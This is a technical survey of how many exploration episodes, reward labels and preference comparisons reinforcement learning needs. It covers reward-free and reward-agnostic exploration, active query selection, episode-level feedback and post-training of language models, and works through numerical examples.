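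Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, replace the separate learning runs with a single one, so the agent doesn't have to relearn the transitions for each new target. They give each pair a made-up reward of 1/(c + n), where n is the number of visits so far and c is a constant. This reward falls with every visit, so the agent moves on to pairs it has visited less often.

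### The price of preparing for every reward

Ridel and Cohen also prove that reward-free exploration needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes in the worst case, if the transition probabilities may change from step to step. An algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2020 attains this number up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is tight. In the running example it comes to 1.25 billion episodes, a hundred times the 12.5 million for a learner that sees its reward. (The permitted error of 0.2 is the largest that the theorem covers, and its other conditions contain an unspecified constant.)

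The additional factor S comes from the number of states an action can lead to. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with probability 0.01, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. Each estimated probability is off by about 0.001. If a reward of 1 was assigned to 50 of the states beforehand, most of these errors cancel, and the estimated value of the action is off by about 0.005. But a person who chooses the reward after seeing the data can assign it to the states that came up too often. The action is still worth about 0.5, but the estimate is about 0.54. Reducing this error from 0.04 to 0.005 takes about 63 times as many tries, and this factor grows in proportion to the number of next states.

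A reward-free guarantee covers every possible reward, including one that is unlucky for the data collected, so it matters even when nobody chooses the reward maliciously. Jin and colleagues have in mind designers who revise a reward by trial and error, looking each time at what the last version produced. Such revisions can depend on the data in ways that are hard to rule out.

The lower bound uses the same effect. In Jin and colleagues' construction, the agent moves down a tree with known transitions to one of n states. Each action there leads to one of 2n final states with almost equal probabilities, and the later reward may favour any subset of the final states. The learner therefore has to learn on the order of n numbers for each action in each of the n states, which gives S²A/ε². If the final states give reward for a number of steps proportional to H, the bound gains a factor of H². Ridel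 and Cohen let the agent wait at the top of the tree and make the probabilities depend on when it leaves, so the learner has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each departure time. This adds the third factor of H.

In reward-agnostic exploration, the reward comes from a small class that doesn't depend on the data, so the learner no longer needs to estimate the whole distribution over next states. A given reward fixes the value of each next state under the best policy, and the learner only needs the average of that value for each state-action pair. With N possible rewards, these averages have to be accurate for all N at once, which multiplies the number of samples needed by about ln N. This factor is 14 for a million rewards. It is 69 for all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of putting a 1 on some of 100 states, which brings back the factor of S, the number of states.

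The saving applies only to the leading term of the bound, the one with 1/ε². The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| What the data must support | Episodes | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, observed while learning | H³SA/ε² | 12.5 million |
| Any reward, Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 125 billion + 25,000 trillion |
| Any reward, tight bound | H³S²A/ε² | 1.25 billion |
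| A reward from a small class, Ridel and Cohen | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 12.5 million + 2.5 billion |
| One fixed reward, not observed, Kong and Yang | H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε | 125 million + 250 million |

In the fourth row, the minor term is 200 times the leading term, and it falls below the leading term only when ε is less than 1/(SH), which is 0.001 here. At ε = 0.2, the formula for a small class of rewards gives twice as many episodes as the formula for every reward, so a team might as well prepare for every reward. Ridel and Cohen's bound is still a large improvement, since the minor term in the best earlier bound for small classes comes to about 300,000 trillion episodes.

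The last row fits a project with one task and one standard of quality. The learner can't see the person's standard, but it is fixed before exploration starts and doesn't depend on the data. Kong and Yang explore by setting all rewards to zero and adding a bonus for rarely visited state-action pairs, and their bound for listed states therefore has no S² in its leading term. For several tasks fixed in advance, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

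Exploration needs even fewer episodes when transitions stay the same throughout an episode. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) rescale rewards so that an episode earns at most 1. Their algorithm then needs about S²A/ε² episodes, a number that depends on the horizon only logarithmically. In these units the running example's ε is 0.02, which gives 125 million episodes. Higher confidence increases this number only slightly, because one factor of S is more exactly S + ln(1/δ). Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises that factor from about 102 to 107.

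Even a billion episodes may be acceptable if a simulator can generate them quickly, but a physical robot that needs ten seconds per episode would take more than 300 years to collect that many.

### Which pairs to label

After exploration, Kong and Yang treat each step of the episode separately, pooling all state-action pairs recorded at that step. The learner also has a class of candidate functions, each of which gives the probability that the person will call a pair good. In the simplest class, this probability is a weighted sum of known features, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

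The learner builds a list of queries one at a time. For each pair in the pool, it finds the largest difference on that pair between any two functions that nearly agree on the pairs already listed. This difference is the pair's uncertainty bonus. If the list contains only shirts, two functions can agree on every shirt and still disagree about a towel, so towels have a large bonus. The learner adds the pair with the largest bonus to the list and recalculates the bonuses. It can choose the same pair more than once, which makes sense because labels are noisy.

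The bonus depends on which pairs are on the list, not on the person's answers, so the learner can finish the list before anyone answers. A team can then give its labellers all the queries in one batch, and many people can work in parallel without waiting for the program. But the learner cannot stop early when the answers are clear. In the unstructured table with labels that are right 80 per cent of the time, stopping early reduced the number of votes from 195,000 to 67,000.

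Once the labels arrive, the program uses least-squares regression to find the function that fits them best. It rounds this function to the nearest member of a finite grid of functions and sets the reward to 1 wherever the rounded probability exceeds one half. The rounding is there only for the proof, which uses the fact that it leaves a finite number of possible reward functions. Kong and Yang believe a finer analysis could make it unnecessary.

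### How many labels are enough

Let m be the margin and dim the complexity of the function class, which is the larger of two numbers. One is the eluder dimension. The other, the Kolmogorov dimension, measures how fast the number of functions needed to approximate the class grows as the approximation becomes finer. For functions that are linear in d features, both are at most of order d. The number of labels per step is then a constant times

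$$\frac{\bigl(\dim^2+\dim\,\ln(1/\delta)\bigr)\,\ln^2(\dim)}{m^2},$$

so the total is of order H·dim²/m², up to logarithms. With dim = 10, m = 0.3 and H = 10, this is 10 × 100/0.09, or about 11,000 labels before constants.

The proof must show that the fitted function is close to the true one on every pair in the pool, including the unlabeled ones. With high probability, the regression produces a function whose squared differences from the true one, summed over the N queries, are at most β², where β² is of order dim. The two functions therefore nearly agree on the queried pairs, and on any other pair they differ by at most that pair's bonus.

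It remains to show that all the bonuses become small. By the definition of the eluder dimension, a class of low dimension can't keep producing pairs on which functions that agree so far still differ widely. The bonuses of the N chosen pairs therefore add up to at most about

$$\beta\sqrt{\dim\cdot N}\;\approx\;\dim\sqrt{N}.$$

The learner always picks the pair with the largest bonus, and a pair's bonus never rises as the list grows, so after N choices no pair in the pool has a bonus above the average, dim/√N. Once that average is below m/2, the fitted function is within m/2 of the true probability for every pair in the pool. Rounding adds at most another m/2 of error. Since the true probability is more than m away from one half, the final function is on the correct side of one half for every pair, and every estimated reward is right.

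The figure of 11,000 is optimistic even by the standards of this proof. Bringing dim/√N down to half the margin takes four times as many labels, or 44,000. Keeping the logarithms in the theorem and setting its constant to 1 instead gives a total of about 90,000, which is more than the 67,000 labels that voting with early stopping needs in the running example without any features. A table with 5,000 entries is too small to show the method's advantage. With a million states, voting would have to cover every entry, while this bound would not change.

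The margin isn't known in advance, so Kong and Yang start with a guess of 0.5 and halve it until every fitted probability in the pool is safely above or below one half. If the true margin is 0.3, this takes two batches of labels, 4,000 for the guess of 0.5 and 16,000 for the guess of 0.25, ignoring constant factors.

### When size and accuracy come back

This query complexity depends on neither the complexity of the environment nor ε, though this independence requires conditions that a project can easily fail to meet. Kong and Yang therefore call it "minimal", but that claim is too strong because they prove no matching lower bound.

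The number of labels is independent of the environment's size only if the reward is simpler than the environment, as it is for the robot looking for a charging station in a crowded building. In an unstructured table, each state-action pair has its own reward, so the dimension at each step is SA = 500. The formula then gives 10 × 500²/0.09, or about 28 million labels, and this number grows with the square of SA. Voting needs about a four-hundredth as many labels, so the bound is far from the true minimum for tables.

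The class must also contain the person's true response function. If labellers mark down shirts that smell of smoke and no feature records smell, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many labels the team buys. A team can guard against this by using a richer class, but the number of labels needed grows with the square of the dimension.

Kong and Yang's theorem keeps the number of labels small by allowing a very large number of exploration episodes. For environments with d features, they assume that the transitions are linear in the features and that no feature is negative. Their bound on the number of exploration episodes is of order A²d⁵dim³H⁴/ε². With d = dim = 10 and the other values of the running example, this is about 600 trillion episodes, before constants and logarithms. This figure should not be taken as a forecast.

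The bound on labels is independent of ε only if rewards are yes-or-no and the margin is fixed, as was true for majority votes on listed states. Kong and Yang extend the method to graded rewards of 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and state that the same bounds hold. The formula is the same, but graded rewards limit the size of the margin. The average answer must be at least the margin away from every boundary between two grades, and neighbouring boundaries are only 1/n apart, so the margin must be below 1/(2n). Representing graded rewards to within 0.02 takes n = 25, which forces the margin below 0.02 and the number of labels above 2.5 million. More generally, the margin must shrink in proportion to ε/H, so the bound becomes H³dim²/ε².

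Another of their extensions drops the fixed margin and assumes only that pairs with answers near one half are rare. Under any policy, the probability of meeting a pair within x of one half must be at most c·x^α, with α between 0 and 1. The algorithm then uses a margin so small that hardly any recorded pair falls inside it. That margin depends on the number of episodes, and through it on everything the labels were supposed not to depend on. For listed states, the bound on labels gains the factor

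$$\left(\frac{H^8S^2A^2}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{H^6S^4A^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Even in the best case, α = 1, halving ε multiplies the first term by 16. This is an upper bound for one method, and a better method might need far fewer labels. Still, the claim of independence depends on the fixed margin. Before relying on the 11,000 figure, a team could test the margin by having several people label the same few hundred clips. If they split almost evenly on many clips, the margin is close to zero.

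### A simulation with seventy reachable pairs

Kong and Yang tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and two-step episodes, with ten actions at the first step and three at the second. A program generated the yes-or-no labels from a linear function of five features, with a default margin of 0.05. They compared the active learner with a passive one that draws its queries at random from the same recorded pairs, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

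The active learner needed about 70 labels to find a 0.02-optimal policy, and the passive one needed about 200. A 0.01-optimal policy took about 150 labels and 2,000 environment steps. With 100 labels, the average error fell from 0.05 at a margin of 0.02 to 0.02 at a margin of 0.05 and 0.005 at a margin of 0.1.

These results support the idea that choosing queries well reduces the number of labels needed, and that a smaller margin increases it. They also show that the bound is loose. For two steps, dimension 5 and a margin of 0.05, the formula H·dim²/m² gives 20,000 labels, over a hundred times as many as the learner used. One reason is that the margin is the minimum over all pairs, and most pairs in a random environment are probably much easier to judge than the hardest one.

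The comparison of 150 labels with 2,000 steps is less informative, because the experimenters fixed the number of steps beforehand and didn't look for the smallest number needed. The environment is also tiny. Every episode starts in the same state, so the agent can encounter at most 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 different pairs. The simulation also satisfies the theorem's assumptions by design, because the labels come from the class of functions that the learner searches and the experimenters removed states that violated the margin. The simulation therefore can't show what happens when real people's answers don't fit any function in that class.

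### Choosing queries for data that already exist

Many teams already have recorded behaviour, such as driving logs or a robot's past attempts, and can skip the first phase. Kong and Yang prove the same bound on the number of labels for such a dataset, but labelling cannot make up for pairs that are missing from it.

Their method aims to get every reward in the pool right, which is more than a good policy needs. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) ask which rewards most affect the final policy. The learner has a dataset without rewards and may choose B states to label. It sets all other rewards to zero and runs a standard learning algorithm. The useful labels lay along the paths of optimal behaviour, and at states from which the agent can return to such a path after a mistake. Choosing states uniformly at random sometimes did surprisingly well compared with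 the obvious rule of choosing the most frequently visited ones, because a rarely visited state can matter a lot.

Their budget, however, counts states rather than human judgements. Choosing a state reveals the rewards of all stored samples from it, so a state with five recorded actions takes at least five labels. Some of their strategies also use feedback that the budget leaves out. The greedy strategy adds one state at a time, and for each candidate it trains a policy and obtains that policy's true average reward. Picking 10 states out of 100 this way takes nearly 1,000 such evaluations. That is far fewer than the 17 trillion needed to try every set of ten, but if a person has to judge each policy's performance, the evaluations could easily cost more than the labels they save.

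Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, do without these evaluations. In their method, called SURE, each query returns the reward of one stored transition. The learner keeps the answer and fits a reward model that fills in the missing rewards. They prove, for environments with linear rewards and transitions, that the policy's loss is at most the sum of two terms. One depends only on the recorded transitions, so labels can't reduce it. The other is proportional to

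$$\sqrt{\text{average of }\sigma^2(s,a)\text{ over the pairs the optimal policy visits}},$$

where σ measures how uncertain the reward model is about a pair. A label is therefore worth most where the model is uncertain and the optimal policy often goes.

Suppose the optimal policy handles shirts 90 per cent of the time and towels 10 per cent, and labels for one give no information about the other. With the simplest settings, σ² is 1/(1 + n) after n labels. If the learner has nine labels for shirts and none for towels, one more shirt label lowers the average of σ² by 0.9 × (1/10 − 1/11), or about 0.008. A first towel label lowers it by 0.1 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.05, about six times as much. A curtain label would not lower the average at all, because the optimal policy never handles curtains, but a learner that chose labels by uncertainty alone would still ask for some, since σ² for curtains is 1.

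Nobody knows where the optimal policy goes before learning it, so SURE uses the policy it has learned so far as a guide. It favours uncertain pairs from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable. If early labels are misleading, they will make this guide misleading too. The learner also has to refit its model and policy after each answer, so the labellers can't work through one long batch. With few labels, SURE came close to the performance of full labelling in experiments across several environments, and it did better than competing ways of choosing what to label. However, each label was the numerical reward of a transition rather than a verdict of good or bad.

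*Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its learner, which starts from a fixed dataset, needs 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread queries evenly or by coverage. Each query goes to a simulator and returns an action, a reward and a next state. Part of the saving comes from learning transitions with fewer samples, so a team can't divide its number of human labels by 3 or by 22. The learner picks the state and the step, but a fixed policy, such as a model of how physicians treat patients, picks the action. If that policy chooses a certain treatment 5 per cent of the time, observing it once takes 20 queries on average, and if the policy never chooses it, the learner can't find out more about it from further queries.

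## Asking for comparisons or verdicts on whole episodes

The labels in the previous sections each concern one step, but people often find a longer stretch of behaviour easier to judge. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that folds clothes. Deciding what reward each arm movement deserves is hard, but checking at the end whether the clothes are folded properly is easy. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) makes the same point about text, where a reader can compare two passages but would struggle to rate every word.

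Comparing two episodes is easier than giving their rewards, but it provides less information. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) note in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that anyone who knows the rewards of two episodes can work out which is better. Knowing which is better, however, isn't enough to recover the rewards. The comparison also covers all H steps at once, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference.

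### What one comparison reveals

The Bradley–Terry model also applies to whole episodes. If the total reward of the first exceeds that of the second by x, a person prefers the first with probability

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The learner may have to determine which episode is better, or by how much. These two tasks are hard in opposite cases, as shown by the rounded numbers below, which are calculated from the model.

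| Difference in total reward | Chance that a person picks the better episode | Comparisons to find the better one with 90% confidence | Comparisons to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 160 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 7 | 130 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 3,800 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 | 550,000 |

When two episodes have nearly equal total reward, each answer about which is better is close to random. If the totals are far apart, one answer is enough to identify the better episode, but almost all further answers will be the same whether the difference is 8 or 10.

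Theorists summarise the second difficulty in a number κ, which is one over the smallest slope of the curve σ. If G is the largest possible difference between two episodes, then

$$\kappa = 2+e^{G}+e^{-G}.$$

This is about 5 for G = 1 and about 22,000 for G = 10. A team can't choose G by rescaling its rewards, because G describes how consistently people answer, which a pilot study can measure. If people prefer the best possible episode to the worst only 73 per cent of the time, G is 1.

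Most published bounds contain κ², which probably overstates how many comparisons are needed. The last column of the table grows only in proportion to κ, because nearly unanimous answers are also less noisy. A team can also avoid comparing extremes directly. Four intermediate episodes split a difference of 10 into five differences of 2. About 1,200 comparisons for each, or 6,000 in total, give the same standard error as 550,000 direct comparisons.

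### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues place an interface between a person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that needs numerical rewards. The algorithm queries the interface for the reward of an episode. The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions and one reference episode, which it generates by taking random actions.

1. If the algorithm has asked about the same episode before, the interface returns the stored answer.
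2. If all remaining candidates nearly agree on how much better the episode is than the reference, it returns the value that any one of them gives.
3. Otherwise, it asks the person m times to compare the episode with the reference and converts the share of favourable answers into a difference in reward. If 73 of 100 answers favour the new episode, the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1.
4. After such a measurement, it discards every candidate whose squared errors on the measured differences add up to more than a fixed limit.

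Only the third step takes a person's time. The interface reaches it only when candidates that fit all earlier measurements still disagree about the new episode, and the eluder dimension of the reward class, d_R, limits how often that can happen. Each such episode takes on the order of d_R·κ²/g² comparisons, where g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. The total is therefore of order

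$$\frac{d_R^2\,\kappa^2}{g^2},$$

up to logarithms. The number of episodes the algorithm plays doesn't appear in this formula. Once the candidates agree, the interface can supply rewards for a billion further episodes without asking anyone. The algorithm also needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards.

The number of comparisons can exceed the number of samples even if it doesn't grow with it. For listed states, the algorithm tolerates an error of order ε/H per step, and d_R is about SA if rewards are the same at every step. If people compare single state-action pairs, κ is about 5 and the formula gives 16 billion comparisons for the running example, although the algorithm takes only 125 million steps. Comparing each of the 500 pairs with a fixed one until the standard error is 0.02 would take at most 6.4 million comparisons. The interface is useful when the environment is large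 and the reward is simple. If people compare whole episodes and G is 10, κ² makes the bound about 19 million times as large as it is for G = 1.

Wang and colleagues also let a person rank K episodes at once, which divides the number of queries by about K. They doubt the saving is real, because their model treats a ranking of several copies of the same two episodes as several independent comparisons.

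The theorem assumes that the learner knows the curve σ and that the curve is nowhere flat. Wang and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify. Suppose one way of folding always gives a middling result, and another gives a perfect or a worthless one with equal probability. Comparisons by a person who never makes a mistake reveal the order of the three results, but not whether the middling one is worth more than half of a perfect one, and the better way of folding depends on that. People who sometimes choose the worse result reveal more, because the frequency of their mistakes depends on how much the results differ in value.

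People may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no reward function fits their answers. The learner can still look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Wang and colleagues give a method for preferences that depend only on the final state. It needs about S²AH³/ε² comparisons, where ε is now an error in the probability of winning. The method asks for a comparison in every round, so the number of labels again grows with the number of samples.

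### Comparing afterwards, or only when in doubt

With the interface, people answer questions while the algorithm is running. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that collects all episodes before anyone compares them. The learner first estimates the transitions by reward-free exploration. It then chooses pairs of policies that differ in ways that earlier pairs don't. For example, if the earlier pairs differ mainly in speed, the next pair may differ in neatness. The learner plays each pair once, and people compare the resulting episodes. Finally, a program finds the reward weights that make the answers most probable and computes a policy.

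For a reward with d features, the number of comparisons is of order κ²d²/ε², without factors for the horizon. It depends on neither S nor A. Zhan and colleagues set this beside a 2021 algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues that asks for a comparison of every pair of episodes it plays, and therefore needs

$$\frac{S^2A\,d+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels. With 100 states, five actions, ten features and G = 1, separating the two phases reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 190. With G = 10 it saves almost nothing, because κ²d² is then by far the larger term.

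The short formula gives 6.5 million comparisons for G = 1 and ε = 0.02. The full theorem also contains a factor of 4H⁵, or 400,000 in the running example, even if all features and weights have length at most 1. (Zhan and colleagues print an exponent of 2G in their formula for κ, but their own definition gives G.)

They also propose a way to keep κ small in long tasks. A person sees one state and two possible actions and says which action is better, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The relevant difference is then the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. The laundry robot can fold at most five shirts in ten steps, so two episodes can differ by 5, but dropping a shirt instead of folding it loses only 1. The smaller difference reduces κ² by a factor of about 870. This question is harder to answer, though, because the person has to know how well the task could still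 go after each action.

Wu and Sun's learner asks only when it is in doubt. In each of T rounds, it plays one episode with its current policy and one with its previous policy. It then draws random reward functions from a distribution around its current estimate, and it asks for a comparison only if these functions disagree about the difference between the two episodes by more than a threshold. If the threshold is T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2, then up to other factors

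$$\text{regret}\approx T^{1-\beta},\qquad \text{comparisons}\approx T^{2\beta}.$$

Over a million rounds, β = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 and uses a comparison in every round. With β = 1/4, the regret is about 32,000, or 0.03 per round, and the learner uses only 1,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons is one over the square of the average loss per round, however many rounds there are, so it grows as 1/ε², as the number of numerical labels did under a budget. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for one-step tasks, which shows that no learner can have better exponents.

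The omitted factors matter more than the exponents at this scale. The bound on comparisons also contains d⁴(κ + B²)², where B limits the length of the reward weights. For ten features, κ ≈ 5 and B = 1, this factor is about 370,000, which raises the bound from 1,000 comparisons to 370 million. That is more than the million rounds in the run, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving.

| Method | When people answer | Comparisons, without logarithms | Main assumptions |
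|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | In batches during learning | d_R²κ²/g² | Known curve σ, true reward in the class, an algorithm that tolerates reward errors of g |
| Zhan and colleagues | After all episodes | κ²d²/ε², times factors for the horizon | Bradley–Terry answers, reward linear in known features, accurate reward-free exploration |
| Wu and Sun | During learning, when in doubt | T^(2β) for regret T^(1−β), times d⁴(κ + B²)² | Known curve σ, rewards and transitions linear in known features |

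Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, study policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in many small steps and are closer to what practitioners use. Their learner fits a reward function to people's comparisons and keeps that function fixed while updating and testing the policy many times. They argue that this is why comparisons can be a small fraction of all samples.

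### One verdict per episode

A verdict of success or failure doesn't require a second episode. In the model of Chatterji and colleagues, each episode has d features, and the probability of success is σ applied to a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights and tries to succeed as often as possible. Over N episodes, the regret is at most of order

$$\left[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\bigl(d^3+B^{3/2}\bigr)\right]\sqrt{N},$$

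plus a term that doesn't grow with N. B again limits the length of the weights, and κ grows roughly as e^B. With ten features, B = 3 and the other values of the running example, the first two terms in the bracket come to about 2,400 and the last to about 15,000. Most of the bound therefore comes from learning ten weights from yes-or-no verdicts. For an average loss of 0.02 in the probability of success, the formula gives about 750 billion episodes. This is an upper bound for one algorithm and doesn't show that verdicts are really so expensive. That algorithm may also take too long to compute, because the best action can depend on everything that has happened in the episode.

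How much a learner loses without step labels depends on how the steps combine into a result. The 2025 paper *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* compares process supervision, in which the learner sees a reward at each step, with outcome supervision, in which it sees only the total reward. The paper treats comparisons of whole episodes as an extension of outcome supervision.

If rewards add up, a total can be as useful as separate labels. Suppose the learner chooses one of two actions at random at each of ten steps, and a person scores the whole episode. Each score depends on all ten choices, and regression can separate their effects. If the error in a total equals ten independent step errors combined, the learner needs ten times as many episodes as it would with separate labels to reach the same precision. But each episode takes one label instead of ten, so the number of labels stays the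 same. If people can score a whole episode as accurately as a single step, the learner needs only a tenth as many labels.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves, however, that if an episode succeeds only when every step is right, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially, even if the data cover every state-action pair well. For example, a ten-step task with five actions per step, one of them right, has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, possible sequences. In 100,000 random episodes, each action appears about 20,000 times at each step, but the chance that any episode succeeds is only 1 per cent. With a label at every step, 21 random episodes, or 210 labels, are enough to find the right action at every step with probability 0.9.

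This is consistent with the result of Chatterji and colleagues. In their model, an episode with nine good steps usually succeeds more often than one with none, so the learner can improve gradually. A curve steep enough to approximate the all-or-nothing rule has a very large κ, and their bound grows with κ.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a compromise in which people label only every k-th step, because having an expert check every step is expensive. In the ten-step task, each labelled step divides the number of sequences to search by five. For this task, it is better to ask people whether all the steps so far are right. If they answer this after the fifth step, the learner can search 3,125 sequences for the first half and then another 3,125 for the second.

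### Several labellers for each episode

If several people judge the same episode, their errors partly cancel. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that plays K episodes. Each time, M labellers compare its episode with one from a fixed reference policy. Regret here measures the lost probability of winning this comparison, not lost reward. Shi and colleagues state that in the worst case, every learner has a regret of at least order

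$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{dHK}{M}},\;\omega\right\},$$

up to logarithms, where ω measures systematic errors in the labels.

Suppose first that there are no such errors. For an average regret of at most ε, divide the first term by K:

$$\sqrt{\frac{dH}{KM}}\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad K\ge\frac{dH}{M\varepsilon^2},\qquad KM\ge\frac{dH}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.02, the total is 250,000 labels, ignoring constant factors. One labeller would need 250,000 episodes. Five would need 50,000 but would still give 250,000 labels between them, so adding labellers helps when episodes are expensive or time is short, but doesn't reduce the wage bill.

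The factor H in this bound is less well supported than the rest. Shi and colleagues work out the proof only for H = 1, where the task is a bandit with d actions and M labels per try. For longer tasks, they refer to standard constructions for learners that see a reward at every step. If the difficulty in those constructions comes from unknown transitions, a learner that explores separately might not need a label for every episode. The d/ε² part, 25,000 in the example, is certainly a number of labels. Once constants are included, the proof for H = 1 guarantees a minimum of only about 510 labels.

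Extra labellers also provide no new information about the transitions, because they all watch the same episodes. Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound for their algorithm in which the term for learning transitions is √(H²d_P³K), where d_P is the number of transition features. This term doesn't contain M, so with d_P = 10, reducing it to 0.02 per episode takes 250 million episodes, however many people watch each one.

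The term ω covers labellers who are wrong in a consistent direction. For each labeller, Shi and colleagues add up, over all episodes, the difference between the actual probability of preferring the learner's episode and the probability for an ideal judge, and they require the total to be at most ω. To prove that the loss from such errors is unavoidable, they construct a task with two actions, one slightly better than the other, and labellers who can't tell them apart. This could happen if one way of folding leaves creases where the camera can't see them. Suppose an ideal judge would prefer the better fold to the reference 53 per cent of the time, but the labellers always split evenly. The labels then don't depend on which action is better, so the learner can do no better than guess and loses 0.015 per episode on average. More episodes or more labellers won't reduce this loss.

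Such errors also limit how many labellers are worth hiring. The benefit of adding labellers fades once √(K/M) falls to about ω, at M = K/ω². With 10,000 episodes and an average error of 0.003 per episode, ω is 30, so having more than about eleven labellers per episode helps little.

Treating biased labels as merely noisy can make the damage much worse. Shi and colleagues prove that a standard optimistic learner that simply pools all labels can have a regret of order ω√K. In the example, this is 3,000, or 0.3 per episode, instead of 30. Their own algorithm keeps the effect of the errors proportional to ω by giving less weight to comparisons about which its estimate is still very uncertain. To set those weights, the team has to supply an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee may fail if the true value is larger. Disagreement between labellers only partly helps to estimate ω, because it doesn't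 reveal errors they all share.

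## Starting from a pretrained language model

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the corresponding MDP, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. With a vocabulary of k tokens and answers of N tokens, each prompt has k^N possible answers. For k = 50,000 and N = 100, that is about 10⁴⁷⁰, so any bound that scales with the number of states is too large to be useful for text.

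Generating text is easier to learn than doing laundry in one respect, because the result of adding a token is known and the learner has no transitions to learn. Only the reward is unknown, so the samples that matter are reward labels.

Developers start from a base model that has learned from a large body of text to write plausible answers, so they don't search through 10⁴⁷⁰ of them. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability α, then 1/α can replace k^N.

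### Waiting for the first correct answer

Suppose a person marks sampled answers as right or wrong without error. The chance that the first n answers are all wrong is (1 − α)^n, which gives the following numbers.

| Reward queries | Correct once in 100 samples | Correct once in a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average up to the first success | 100 | 1 million |
| For a 50% chance of a success | 69 | 693,000 |
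| For a 90% chance of a success | 230 | 2.3 million |

Labeling mistakes matter more when successes are rare. If the person wrongly accepts one in 100 bad answers, about half of the accepted answers in the first column are correct, compared with about one in 10,000 in the second. A team can recheck only the accepted answers, which adds roughly 10,000 labels per million.

### Post-training with policy gradients

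One success on one prompt is not yet a good model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how many reward queries it takes to get from a base model to one that is nearly always right. In their setting each prompt x has exactly one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and all other answers earn 0. The model chooses the i-th token with probability

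$$p_w(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})=\frac{e^{\langle w,\,\phi(x,y_1,\dots,y_i)\rangle}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\langle w,\,\phi(x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},y')\rangle}}.$$

Here φ is a fixed list of features with length at most 1, and w is the list of weights that training adjusts. This corresponds to a neural network in which only the last layer still learns. They assume that some weights w\* of length 1 score the correct next token at least ρ above every other token, provided that the tokens before it are correct. (They write γ for this separation, which has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

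A policy-gradient method makes rewarded answers more likely. In the simplest version, the learner samples an answer y, receives its reward r, and changes the weights by

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\eta\,r\,\nabla\log p_w(y\mid x),$$

where η is the step size. A wrong answer has r = 0 and changes nothing, so the learner learns only from successes. If it samples from the base model, asks for one label per prompt, and the base model is right with probability at least α on every prompt, the number of prompts and labels needed for an average error of ε is of order

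$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,\rho^2\,\varepsilon},$$

up to logarithms. With a fixed step size the bound has an additional factor N, which disappears if the steps get shorter when the gradient is long.

The classical perceptron algorithm, which also learns weights from its mistakes, shows where 1/ρ² comes from. When each answer is a single token, each correction adds to w the features of the right token minus those of the wrong one, so w grows by at least ρ in the direction of w\*. After M corrections, the length of w is therefore at least Mρ. But the learner makes a correction only when w favours the wrong token, so the added vector has no positive component along w, and the length of w can't exceed 2√M. Together, these bounds imply that M is at most 4/ρ².

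Asking several times about the same prompt saves labels. In a second version of the method, the learner first tries an answer from its current model. If that is wrong, it draws up to about 1/α more answers, half of them on average from the base model and half uniformly at random, and stops at the first success. The current model fails on only about 1/ρ² prompts during the whole run, so the learner pays for the long search only that often. On the other prompts, of which there are about 1/(ρ²ε), one label is enough. The total is of order

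$$\frac{1}{\rho^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the two formulas give these numbers of labels:

| | Correct once in 100 samples | Correct once in a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| One label per prompt | 20 million | 200 billion |
| Several labels on failed prompts | 1.2 million | 10 billion |

The omitted factor includes a squared logarithm, which is about 300 for answers of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Like the tabular bounds, the table is better for comparing cases than for setting a budget.

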